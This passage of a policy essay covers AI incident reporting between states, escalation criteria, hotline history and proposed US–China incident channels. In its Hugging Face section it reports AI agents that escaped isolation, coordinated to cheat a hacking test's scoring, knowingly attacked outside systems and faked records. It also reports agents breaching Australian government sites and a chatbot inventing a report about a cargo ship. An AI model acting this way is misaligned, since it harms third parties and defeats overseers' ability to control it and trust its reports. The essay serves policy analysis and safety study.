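States report accidents anyway if they expect others to find out, if they need help, or if they fear what a rival will think. Expected discovery and fear of a rival's reaction probably both influenced Gorbachev's message about K-219. The need for help was decisive in 2005, when a small Russian submarine became trapped off Kamchatka. This time the navy asked for foreign help within about a day. A British remote-controlled vehicle freed the submarine, and all seven men aboard survived.

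The choice can be put as a simple calculation. Suppose that owning up costs a state *C*, that being found out costs it *D*, and that the chance of being found out is *p*. If reporting also brings help worth *H*, the state does better to report when

*p* > (*C* − *H*) ÷ *D*.

Suppose reporting an accident would do a state 10 units of harm, and being caught hiding it would do 40. With no help available, the state should report when the chance of discovery is above 25%. Help worth 6 units lowers this threshold to 10%. If the accident also breaches an agreement, so that reporting does 20 units of harm, the threshold without help rises to 50%. These numbers are invented, and officials often care more about their own careers than about the national interest. But the calculation suggests that military AI will be a hard case, because a failure inside a data centre may never come to light, whereas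 a reactor's fallout is difficult to hide.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented AI incident so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research and published the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

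OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had given many of the agents tasks that turned out to be impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. They mostly discussed how to cheat on the test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently hoping to learn how the test was scored. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined because it might help the group. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained faked entries, though all the fakes it found were small.

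The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the records. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, which excluded the agents' behaviour in earlier training, the adequacy of the company's safeguards and its handling of the incident.

The important question for notification is who knew what and when. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's own account.

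| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation, whose leaders do not grasp the significance of the messages |
| 8 July | Testing resumes |
| 10–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked, without knowing by whom |
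| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI prompts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |

If the victim had been a Chinese company, then from 16 to 20 July China would have known about a serious break-in from abroad, and the US government could not have offered an innocent explanation because OpenAI did not have one. In *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, how Americans would have seen the same intrusion if a foreign state had carried it out on purpose. Chaudhry expected them to call it dangerous cyber-espionage and eventually respond with an indictment or sanctions.

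### Eight criteria for escalation

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide which AI incidents need an international response. The method has eight criteria and three possible outcomes. *Escalate* means governments need to coordinate, *alert* means they should share information or offer support, and *discard* means no international response is needed.

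An incident escalates at once if it meets the third criterion, which covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer's loss of control. As with the diseases listed in the health regulations, nobody has to wait for harm. Any other incident escalates only if its harm crosses borders and rates 4 or 5 on a five-point severity scale. Less severe incidents can still lead to an alert.

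Applying the criteria to the July case gives the following results.

| Criterion | July 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help to cause the incident? | Yes |
| 2. Do existing rules exclude this field, as many exclude military AI? | No |
| 3. Does it meet a condition for immediate escalation? | Yes, OpenAI lost control of its agents |
| 4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents? | Yes, agents had behaved similarly since May |
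| 5. Did it cause a recognised kind of harm, and was the harm severe? | Harm, but probably below level 4 |
| 6. Does containing it require international coordination? | Possibly, since the agents reached servers in several regions |
| 7. Did permanent damage in one country affect others? | No sign of it |
| 8. Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that others share? | Yes, other developers soon disclosed similar cases |

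The July incident therefore escalates, but only because of the third criterion. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets, which is far from catastrophic. Without the third criterion, the result would probably be an alert.

Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten other incidents. They classified five as "escalate", including a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used AI, two as "alert", and three as "discard". The first discarded incident was an alleged poison plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played any part. The second was OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. The third was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets, which the second criterion excluded because it was military,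 regardless of its severity.

The researchers chose and judged the incidents themselves, so the test is better at exposing awkward cases than at measuring how reliable the criteria are. One such case was the mass production of sexual deepfakes, where no single image was severe enough to escalate. Grouping the images under the fourth criterion was supposed to solve this, but the paper says both that the group passed the severity test and that it never reached level 4 in any category of harm.

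The researchers also classed an agent's public campaign against a software developer as an alert, although they listed it under loss of control. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it used. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether an agent is out of control or following its owner's instructions.

Between states, the third criterion may cover too many incidents. Read strictly, it was met in late May, before the agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Xinhua, California said in its lawsuit that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, 27 of which it had made public. If every developer in both countries produced that many notices, officials might stop reading them carefully. Loss of control is a sensible trigger for a report to a developer's own government, but for a notice to a rival, it would be better to also require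 some effect outside the developer's systems.

### From the laboratory to the government

As with training runs, a government cannot report accidents that its companies have not disclosed to it. California's law on advanced AI requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. Yet a senior official in that office told legislators in August that the attack on Hugging Face had not met the threshold for reporting, Mission Local reported.

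*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour and demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

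When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's report in late August showed that some had faked their records, which makes the fourth category more plausible. But METR found that the agents meant to fool the test's automatic scoring system rather than people, so a lawyer could still argue either way about whether the category applies. This is a poor basis for a reporting duty, because a company has to investigate an incident thoroughly before it knows whether to report it.

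California may pass the reports it receives to the federal government but does not have to, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would require incident reports from any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) notes that China has required AI companies to report illegal content to the government since 2023. Illegal content is a different kind of incident from an agent escaping from a test.

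In the Australian case, most of the delay came before OpenAI notified the government. An OpenAI agent got into the government's health statistics portal on 18 June. The company discovered this on 11 August and wrote to the agency concerned on 10 September, using a public mailbox meant for reports of security flaws, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The agency told Australia's cyber-intelligence service on 15 September.

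- OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach.
- It took another 30 days to report it.
- The message took 5 more days to reach the service that could assess it.

That makes 89 days. A rule requiring Washington to notify a foreign government within 24 hours would not have shortened any of these delays, because it would apply only once Washington knew. OpenAI later apologised for its slow response (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). OpenAI was writing to a friendly government. It might well be more cautious about telling Beijing, and its lawyers might forbid it.

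A legal duty to report accidents would help, but companies also consider what happens to those that report. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face hack and the company's public statements about its safety. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. METR acknowledged that its own report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and said this concern affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

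Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine industries and found that few systems both help people learn from accidents and hold someone responsible for them. People do not volunteer information to an office that may fine them. American aviation has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of employees, and one study estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported. Nobody blames the pilot for these collisions, which probably makes reporting more likely.

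A government could likewise have one office that receives urgent incident reports from companies and passes them abroad if necessary, and another that investigates and punishes. It could promise not to use a company's first report as evidence against that company, but still prosecute using evidence it found independently. Companies would still worry about their reputation, but they would risk less by reporting.

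### Choosing a trigger

Arnold and Llerena would have incidents reported when the government can learn something important about risk from them, such as an unexpected ability or a security failure. That suits a domestic regulator, whose purpose is to learn. But no government would send this information to a rival, because the rival would like to learn the same things.

Notice of accidents between states is meant to prevent inadvertent escalation. The choice of trigger determines whether a state would give notice of an attack like July's on a foreign company, or of a military drone that strays over a border without doing any damage.

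| Trigger | Break-in at a foreign company | Stray military drone |
|---|---|---|
| Death, injury or very large damage, as in most of California's categories | No | No |
| Loss of control, as Gomez and colleagues propose | Yes | No, where the rules exclude military AI |
| Unauthorised access to computers in the other country, as Paul Triolo suggests | Yes | No |
| A possible nuclear detonation that risks war, as in the main duty of 1971 | No | No |
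| An AI system has an effect in the other country that no human authorised | Yes | Yes |

The last trigger seems the most useful. It doesn't require anyone to measure harm or predict whether a war might follow, and it leaves out most failures that stay inside a laboratory. But it depends on whether a human authorised the effect, which may take time to establish. Gomez and colleagues rejected intent as a criterion because officials can seldom determine it at the start. The agreement could therefore require a notice whenever a state has good reason to suspect that nobody authorised the effect.

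The deadline should run from that first suspicion, so that nobody gains time by assessing slowly. The first message could then be very short, with a fuller one to follow, since early explanations are often wrong. For example, OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that its models had been looking for the answers to the test, but METR concluded five weeks later that they had mainly been trying to find out how it was scored.

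The victim's government should also be able to start the exchange. Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did, and in a similar case abroad, the victim's government could ask the United States whether an American system was responsible. The United States would then have to ask its laboratories and reply within, say, 24 hours, even if only to say that it was still checking. The 1971 agreement and the health regulations both provide for such questions. A government might abuse them to find out what a rival's laboratories were testing, so the rival would need to disclose only whether its systems were involved and whether they had stopped.

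### What an armed force would report

An armed force would be most willing to report an accident that its rival had already noticed. If a drone strays over the border or an uncrewed boat fires without orders, the rival already knows that something has happened, so a report reveals only that it was unintended. Admitting this is embarrassing, but usually better than letting the rival assume it was an attack.

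A state would be reluctant to report a false alarm in its warning system. If the alarm made its bombers scatter, a rival that saw them would need an explanation, but a full one would reveal that the system can be fooled, and the rival might try to find out how. The state would probably say that the movement was a mistake and leave out the cause.

Accidents with cyber agents are even harder to report. If an agent built for espionage escapes from an exercise and enters a rival's network, reporting it means admitting that the agent exists and helping the rival find others like it. A government would probably keep quiet unless the damage was spreading or discovery seemed certain. In those cases, a notice could do more good than one about a missile, because a cyberattack can last long enough for a warning to help. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and a warning on the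 first day might have cut it short. For a cyber agent, the 1971 duty to make a weapon harmless would mean stopping the agent or telling the rival enough to block it.

Armed forces are unlikely to report a targeting model's failure in a closed test or the theft of a model's weights. The state notified of a theft might be the one that committed it.

A first message about a stray drone might read: "One of our uncrewed aircraft crossed the border at 02:10 near the northern crossing. Nobody ordered this. It is unarmed and we cannot control it. It has fuel until about 02:50. No other aircraft is following it. You may shoot it down. Our duty officer is on the line." This message reveals almost nothing about how the drone works. The permission to shoot is the most persuasive part, because a state that had sent the drone to spy would be reluctant to hand it over.

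## Hotlines and the US–China channel for AI incidents

A message about a stray drone is useful only if the other side reads it while the drone is still in the air. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, the US government took about twelve hours to receive, decode and translate a letter of roughly 3,000 words from Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, sent his coded reports to Moscow by Western Union, and later recalled that a bicycle messenger collected them.

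### How the Moscow–Washington hotline worked

The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union opened in August 1963 used teleprinters, not telephones. A cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki linked the machines in the Pentagon and Moscow, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. The teleprinters sent about 66 words a minute, so Khrushchev's letter would have taken 45 minutes to send.

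Text had several advantages over speech. A live interpreter can get a word wrong, and a leader on the telephone may answer too fast. With the teleprinters, each side wrote in its own language and the other side's translators worked from the printed page. A leader could reread a message and consult advisers before replying.

Military staff monitored the Washington–Moscow hotline day and night, and the two sides took turns sending a test message every hour. The Americans favoured passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain, and the Soviets sent Chekhov. A Finnish farmer once cut the cable with a plough, but the hourly tests made it unlikely that either side would mistake a broken line for the other's refusal to reply.

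The hotline was first used in a real crisis during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin sent a message on the first day, 5 June 1967. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, recalled learning that morning that the line ended at the Pentagon and telling his staff to extend it to the White House. Kosygin and US President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about twenty messages by 10 June.

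The most useful hotline message of the 1967 Arab–Israeli war was probably one that Lyndon Johnson sent to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on 8 June. Israeli forces had attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, which Israel called a mistake, and the US Navy was sending aircraft towards the ship. The Soviet fleet was watching and might have thought that the Americans were joining the war. Johnson told Kosygin what had happened and that the aircraft were going only to investigate, in a message that might have arrived after the aircraft if he had sent it by embassy telegram. Kosygin passed the information on to Egypt.

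Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast. In December 1979 Jimmy Carter used the line to protest the invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had asked for help, which made Carter trust him less.

*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that Washington and Moscow used the hotline dozens of times. Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, called it "invaluable in major crises". Nobody can show that it prevented a war, since neither side wanted one in any of these crises. But in the message about the *Liberty*, Washington explained a military movement before Moscow could misread it.

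### An office for routine messages

A leaders' hotline is a poor way to send routine notices because any message on it is a sign of crisis. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, handle routine notices instead. A duty officer in one capital sends a notice on a standard form, and a duty officer in the other confirms receipt and passes it on. By early 2023, the United States and Russia had exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START alone. Most were about the movement of missiles and bombers or the arrangements for inspections.

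In 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed that officials could also use the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres to ask about cyber incidents. The Obama administration used them in October 2016 to warn Russia not to interfere in the American presidential election. This may be the closest either country has come to sending a message about an AI incident, because it concerned an intrusion by software for which Russia denied responsibility. The message reached Moscow quickly, but the reply was noncommittal, and the American duty officers had no way to get a better one.

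### Calls to Beijing

The United States and China have no office like this. They have a telephone line between their presidents, agreed in 1998, a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries, agreed in 2008 and extended to video in 2015, and a hotline on cybercrime, set up in 2016. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that a call on the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 lasted about sixty hours, so under that rule a call requested when it began could not have taken place until it was mostly over.

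Freeman and McFarland go through the occasions when Americans tried to reach China in a crisis.

| Year | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US aircraft bomb China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake | Jiang Zemin refuses Bill Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | A Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 collide near Hainan | The foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
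| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledges American radio messages, then ignores them |
| 2020 | China fears an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley gets through on the Defense Telephone Link and reassures his counterpart |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House, visits Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin cannot reach their counterparts |
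| 2023 | A US Air Force fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refuses Austin's call |

In 1999, 2001, 2022 and 2023, Beijing considered itself the injured party, and the Americans were calling to calm things down. Milley could offer China an assurance it badly wanted, that no attack was coming. The pattern suggests that Chinese leaders take calls when they need information and refuse them when a conversation would seem to excuse what the Americans had done.

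The Belgrade bombing is the most worrying of these cases for AI because Clinton was calling about an accident. American planners had picked the wrong building, partly because their maps were outdated, and the bombs killed three Chinese journalists. If an American AI agent did serious damage in China, American officials would again want to explain a technical mistake to an angry government, and these cases suggest it could take days to get through.

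### Seatbelts for speeders

According to Freeman and McFarland, Chinese leaders see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders". American ships and aircraft operate close to China, and a hotline that makes encounters safer would let the United States send more ships and aircraft. This is the most serious objection to the premise that communication does not embolden the other side.

A hotline's effect on the risk of war depends on how many encounters occur and how likely each is to turn into a fight. If a working hotline halved that likelihood from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, American commanders would have to more than double the number of encounters before a fight became more likely overall. If they increased patrols, and therefore encounters, by half, the risk would still fall by a quarter.

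China could accept these numbers and still object, because it does not want the patrols at all. A 50 per cent increase in patrols would be a loss for Beijing even if each one were safer. Its leaders may also think that leaving hotline calls unanswered makes American commanders more careful.

There is little sign that having a hotline leads the United States to patrol more. It resumed surveillance flights off the Chinese coast about five weeks after the 2001 collision, and it kept patrolling through 2022 and 2023 while Beijing wasn't answering its calls. If the patrols had depended on the hotline, the United States would have been expected to cut them back when it failed. It seems to decide on patrols for other reasons, so a better hotline probably wouldn't lead to many more.

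With AI, the equivalent of speeding would be careless testing. A laboratory that tests hacking agents without isolating them properly puts foreigners at risk, and if its government can easily explain each escape, it will face fewer consequences for the next one. China could reasonably refuse to accept an endless series of American apologies. To meet this objection, the two governments could require the sender of each notice to state what it has shut down, and discuss repeated failures with the same cause at a regular meeting. The objection is also weaker for AI than at sea. Chinese warships rarely patrol near California, but an agent built by a Chinese developer could get into an American network just as easily as an American agent could get into a Chinese one.

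### Why nobody picks up

Freeman and McFarland give other reasons for China's silence that matter for the design of a channel. One is that Chinese strategists write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, so an early call might lose an advantage. Another is the imbalance of power. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that Washington and Moscow could talk openly because their forces were roughly equal, while China is weaker and less free to do so. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University argues that Beijing prioritizes secrecy and its ability to retaliate.

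Differences in officials' authority can also delay communication. An American officer well below the top may have authority to deal with an incident as it happens. In China, information flows down more easily than up, and a junior official who spoke directly to a foreign government could be accused of foreign influence. Chinese officials therefore don't talk to the Americans until their leaders have settled on a response, which may take days.

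A text link would help with this. Christian Ruhl, an expert on global risks whom Freeman and McFarland cite, suggests a text-only hotline on which an official can acknowledge a message without formally replying. A Chinese duty officer could press a "received" button without speaking for the government. China's leaders would then have the American account while they decided what to do, whether or not they wanted to talk.

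Acknowledging a message does not help if the sender wants something returned. The Chinese ship that took an American drone in 2016 acknowledged the radio calls, but China kept the drone for several more days. A notice of an accident, however, usually asks only that the recipient wait before responding. In 1999 a text link would have delivered Clinton's explanation of the Belgrade embassy bombing to Jiang the same day, though Jiang might not have believed it.

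Freeman and McFarland also recommend quiet, regular meetings that neither side will want to cancel. Their model is the talks between American and Chinese ambassadors that began in the 1950s, when the two governments did not recognise each other and Dwight Eisenhower was threatening China with nuclear weapons. The diplomats reportedly spent much of the time shouting, but they kept meeting until Henry Kissinger went to Beijing in 1971. The meetings were not tied to a summit and attracted little attention, so suspending them would have been a weak way to show anger.

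Freeman and McFarland also propose a non-political American coordinator who stays in post when the president changes, and more support for unofficial meetings between retired officers and scholars. Both used to work at the US Institute of Peace, a publicly funded body that ran such contacts until the government closed it, so they are not neutral about their value. Still, the 2020 case supports them. Retired officers and scholars told the Pentagon what China feared before Milley's call, so he knew what to say.

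### From Geneva to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI in November 2023, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. A White House technology official and a State Department envoy led the American side, and the department of China's foreign ministry that handles North America led the Chinese side. The talks did not continue after Donald Trump returned to office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to staffing, because the diplomats in Geneva had neither technical knowledge of advanced models nor authority over them. This explanation may be too simple, since new administrations often drop their predecessors' dialogues regardless of who runs them.

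Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, a Chinese spokesman said that the two leaders had agreed to a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Washington issued no matching statement, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would discuss a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. He said this would probably happen within four to eight weeks, but it took about eighteen.

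In spring 2026, an AI error nearly caused a clash between the United States and China. During the conflict with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and troops assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and saw that it was baseless. CNN reported this on 18 September, citing four sources, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

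Two days after CNN's story, Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met for trade talks in New York, where their teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). In Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel. Huxiu suggests from the timing that the cargo ship led to the channel. Neither government has said so, and they had been planning a dialogue since May, but the story may have given them a reason to hurry.

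The White House published the results of Xi's state visit late on 25 September, and China published its own list the next day. The table compares the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) with Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
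| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Staff, deadline, duty to reply | None | None |

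The names differ because Trump dislikes the word "artificial". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but continued to use its own. Using different terms is harmless as long as both mean the same thing. But if a simple autopilot sank a ship, an official looking for an excuse could say that nothing "superintelligent" was involved.

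The two texts describe the promise to create a channel in almost the same words. The Chinese list ends with a separate item, in which the two armed forces agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Accidents with military AI might fall under that memorandum instead of the AI channel, but neither text makes this clear. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had already announced new military channels with China in November 2025, which Freeman and McFarland called a ritual unlikely to have any practical effect.

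### From Washington to Shenzhen

On 28 September China's commerce ministry said the AI dialogue would be part of the two countries' trade consultations, led by He and Bessent. It counted the September talks as the first session and said the next would take place before the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Bessent suggested the talks could cover agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, Yeni Şafak reported in *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

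Huxiu describes a disagreement over who decides when an incident is serious enough to report. China wants equal treatment and does not want the United States to set the threshold alone. Chinese experts also seem to want more than incident notifications. Li Yan, who directs technology and cybersecurity research at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Beijing think tank, wrote after the summit that the two countries could warn each other of risks, report incidents and draw red lines around dangerous behaviour. A red line might be a rule of conduct or a limit on capabilities.

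In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. VOA noted that he did not say whether the channel was operating. A week later, the governments had still not announced who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

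Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November and reached an understanding about human involvement in military operations. Xi called for closer coordination against the risks of AI, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. There was no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

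By 5 December 2026, neither government had announced that the channel was open. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Placing AI under the trade talks has a clear advantage because Bessent and He deal with each other often and can both reach their presidents, so a message between them would not get stuck with junior officials. But a quarrel over trade could also shut down the channel. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through foreign data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Elmgren and Koh warn that China has previously demanded concessions in return for taking part in such arrangements. It could easily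 do so again when the same two people also negotiate tariffs.

### A civilian channel

Elmgren and Koh of IAPS published a design after the Beijing summit for a voluntary channel used only to pass on facts about urgent AI incidents. Officials would not use it to assign blame, exchange intelligence or argue about AI policy. It would cover malfunctions, loss of control, theft and misuse by non-state groups, and accidental cross-border effects. The two governments would deal elsewhere with hostile acts by a state.

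Under the proposal, civilian agencies would run the channel, because China tends to suspend military contacts first when relations worsen. The US State Department could lead for Washington, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the government and deals with the companies that make them. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. Officials would exchange routine messages between emergencies, as operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline exchanged passages from Shakespeare and Chekhov.

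This design suits an accident like the July break-in. If an American agent got into a Chinese company's servers, CAISI could ask the American laboratories about it, and the Chinese regulator could tell the company which connections to block. The staff at each end would understand the problem and could discuss it without a general's permission.

The channel would have done little about the cargo ship. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as something that threatens life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. A mistaken report about one ship might not qualify, even if troops had boarded it. The boarding would also have been a deliberate act by the United States, though based on false information, so other mechanisms would have had to handle it. The State Department's duty officer might not have known about a secret operation until Beijing asked.

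### A standing dialogue

IAPS later published a larger design, by Sarah Godek and Elmgren, that also includes the armed forces. A coordinating group would oversee separate military and non-military subgroups, which would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. The two countries would adapt their existing defence links to handle accidents involving military AI in the physical world.

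Godek and Elmgren take their model from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. They argue that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. Officials have met under the agreement for more than 25 years, but China cancelled the meetings in August 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. A civilian subgroup might keep working through a break like that if it did not depend on the military one.

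The military subgroup would have been the right place to raise the cargo ship incident, but the telephone would have been too slow, because the aircraft would have reached the ship long before the 48 hours' notice ran out. The dialogue would have been more useful in the autumn, after the story came out. At the next meeting, Chinese officers could have asked whether American analysts now had to check a chatbot's claims before anyone launched an operation. American officers might have answered, since they had an interest in showing they had fixed the problem. The two navies settled complaints in much the same way at their yearly reviews.

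### The people who know and the people who decide

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" but does not propose a design for the channel. In both countries, the officials who understand advanced models are not the ones with power. CAISI knows the most about advanced models in the US government but has no authority to give orders. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. The Treasury has the president's confidence but only a small staff to coordinate the many agencies that claim a role. In China, several ministries, the security services and the armed forces have a stake in AI, and no body has clear authority to judge the risks of the most advanced models. Asia Society expects one or two years of work to produce a loose set of technical and political contacts rather than a single treaty.

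The cargo ship case fits this description well. Special Operations Command knew about the operation, CAISI might have been able to explain why the chatbot made up the report, and Bessent could have telephoned He. None of them could have done the others' jobs. Someone would first have had to bring them together, probably within an hour or two, and no agency was responsible for doing so. Asia Society's advice would have helped only if the government had acted on it months earlier.

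### What a channel could have said about the ship

No channel could have replaced the senior analyst who stopped the operation. If the Americans had asked Beijing whether the ship was carrying nuclear parts, the Chinese government would have said no either way, and a crew carrying them would have had time to throw them overboard.

A channel might have helped if the analyst had missed the error and the boarding had begun. China would have seen American troops seize one of its ships during a war in the region, without knowing whether they meant to take others. A message like Johnson's in 1967 could have said that the Americans were boarding one ship to look for a particular cargo, did not intend to stop other ships, and would release this one if they found nothing. It would not have needed to mention AI, and nobody would yet have known that AI was to blame. A second message could have admitted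 the error later. China would still have been furious, but it would have had less reason to send warships to protect every other cargo ship in the area.

To send such a message, the office would need someone with access to military operations. At the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, that person is the deputy director. According to Elmgren and Koh, the director comes from the State Department and the deputy is a serving senior officer, usually from the air force. For an AI version, they suggest giving the deputy's post to CAISI, which makes sense for accidents in civilian laboratories. A channel that also covered military AI would also need a senior officer with permission to call the command that launched the aircraft and ask what they were doing.

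## Checking what a rival declares

A government that receives a notice needs to know whether it is true and whether the sender has left anything out. A rival might announce that it will use a named data centre in March to train a model that finds ships in satellite images. The government may be able to confirm by satellite that the data centre was busy all month, but satellites won't show whether the rival trained a second, undeclared model somewhere else.

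Nuclear inspectors learned that omissions are much harder to find than false statements. For decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked nuclear material at sites that governments had declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that this system repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite the inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, which now relies partly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites. Baker found no major failure of the strongest version of the system.

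### Why a limit needs better checks than a notice

A state that accepts a capability limit may fall behind without knowing it if its rival cheats, so it wants to detect every serious breach while it can still respond.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts numbers on this for two countries that agree to pause the development of advanced AI. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly carries on gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond. If the other finds out in time, it resumes its own work and the cheat gets only 1. With a chance *p* of timely detection, cheating is therefore worth

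1 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*).

This falls below 2.5 once *p* passes about 32%, so even fairly poor monitoring can make cheating not worthwhile. But a government might not be satisfied, since a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting that figure to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would be willing to pay for.

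The problem also gets worse during the pause. Both countries keep adding computing power, so a secret project needs less and less time to catch up with the leader. In Gan's example it needs 12 months at the start and less than six after two years. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. But it seems right that monitoring has to be better when a country can gain from cheating sooner.

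A state that only receives notices gives up nothing, because it can continue its own programme whether or not they are true. If it fails to detect a lie, it is in roughly the same position as if it had received no notices. Many notices also concern something the receiver will soon see for itself, such as a drone swarm near the border, so it can benefit from them without searching the rest of the rival's territory.

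### When the notice is a lie

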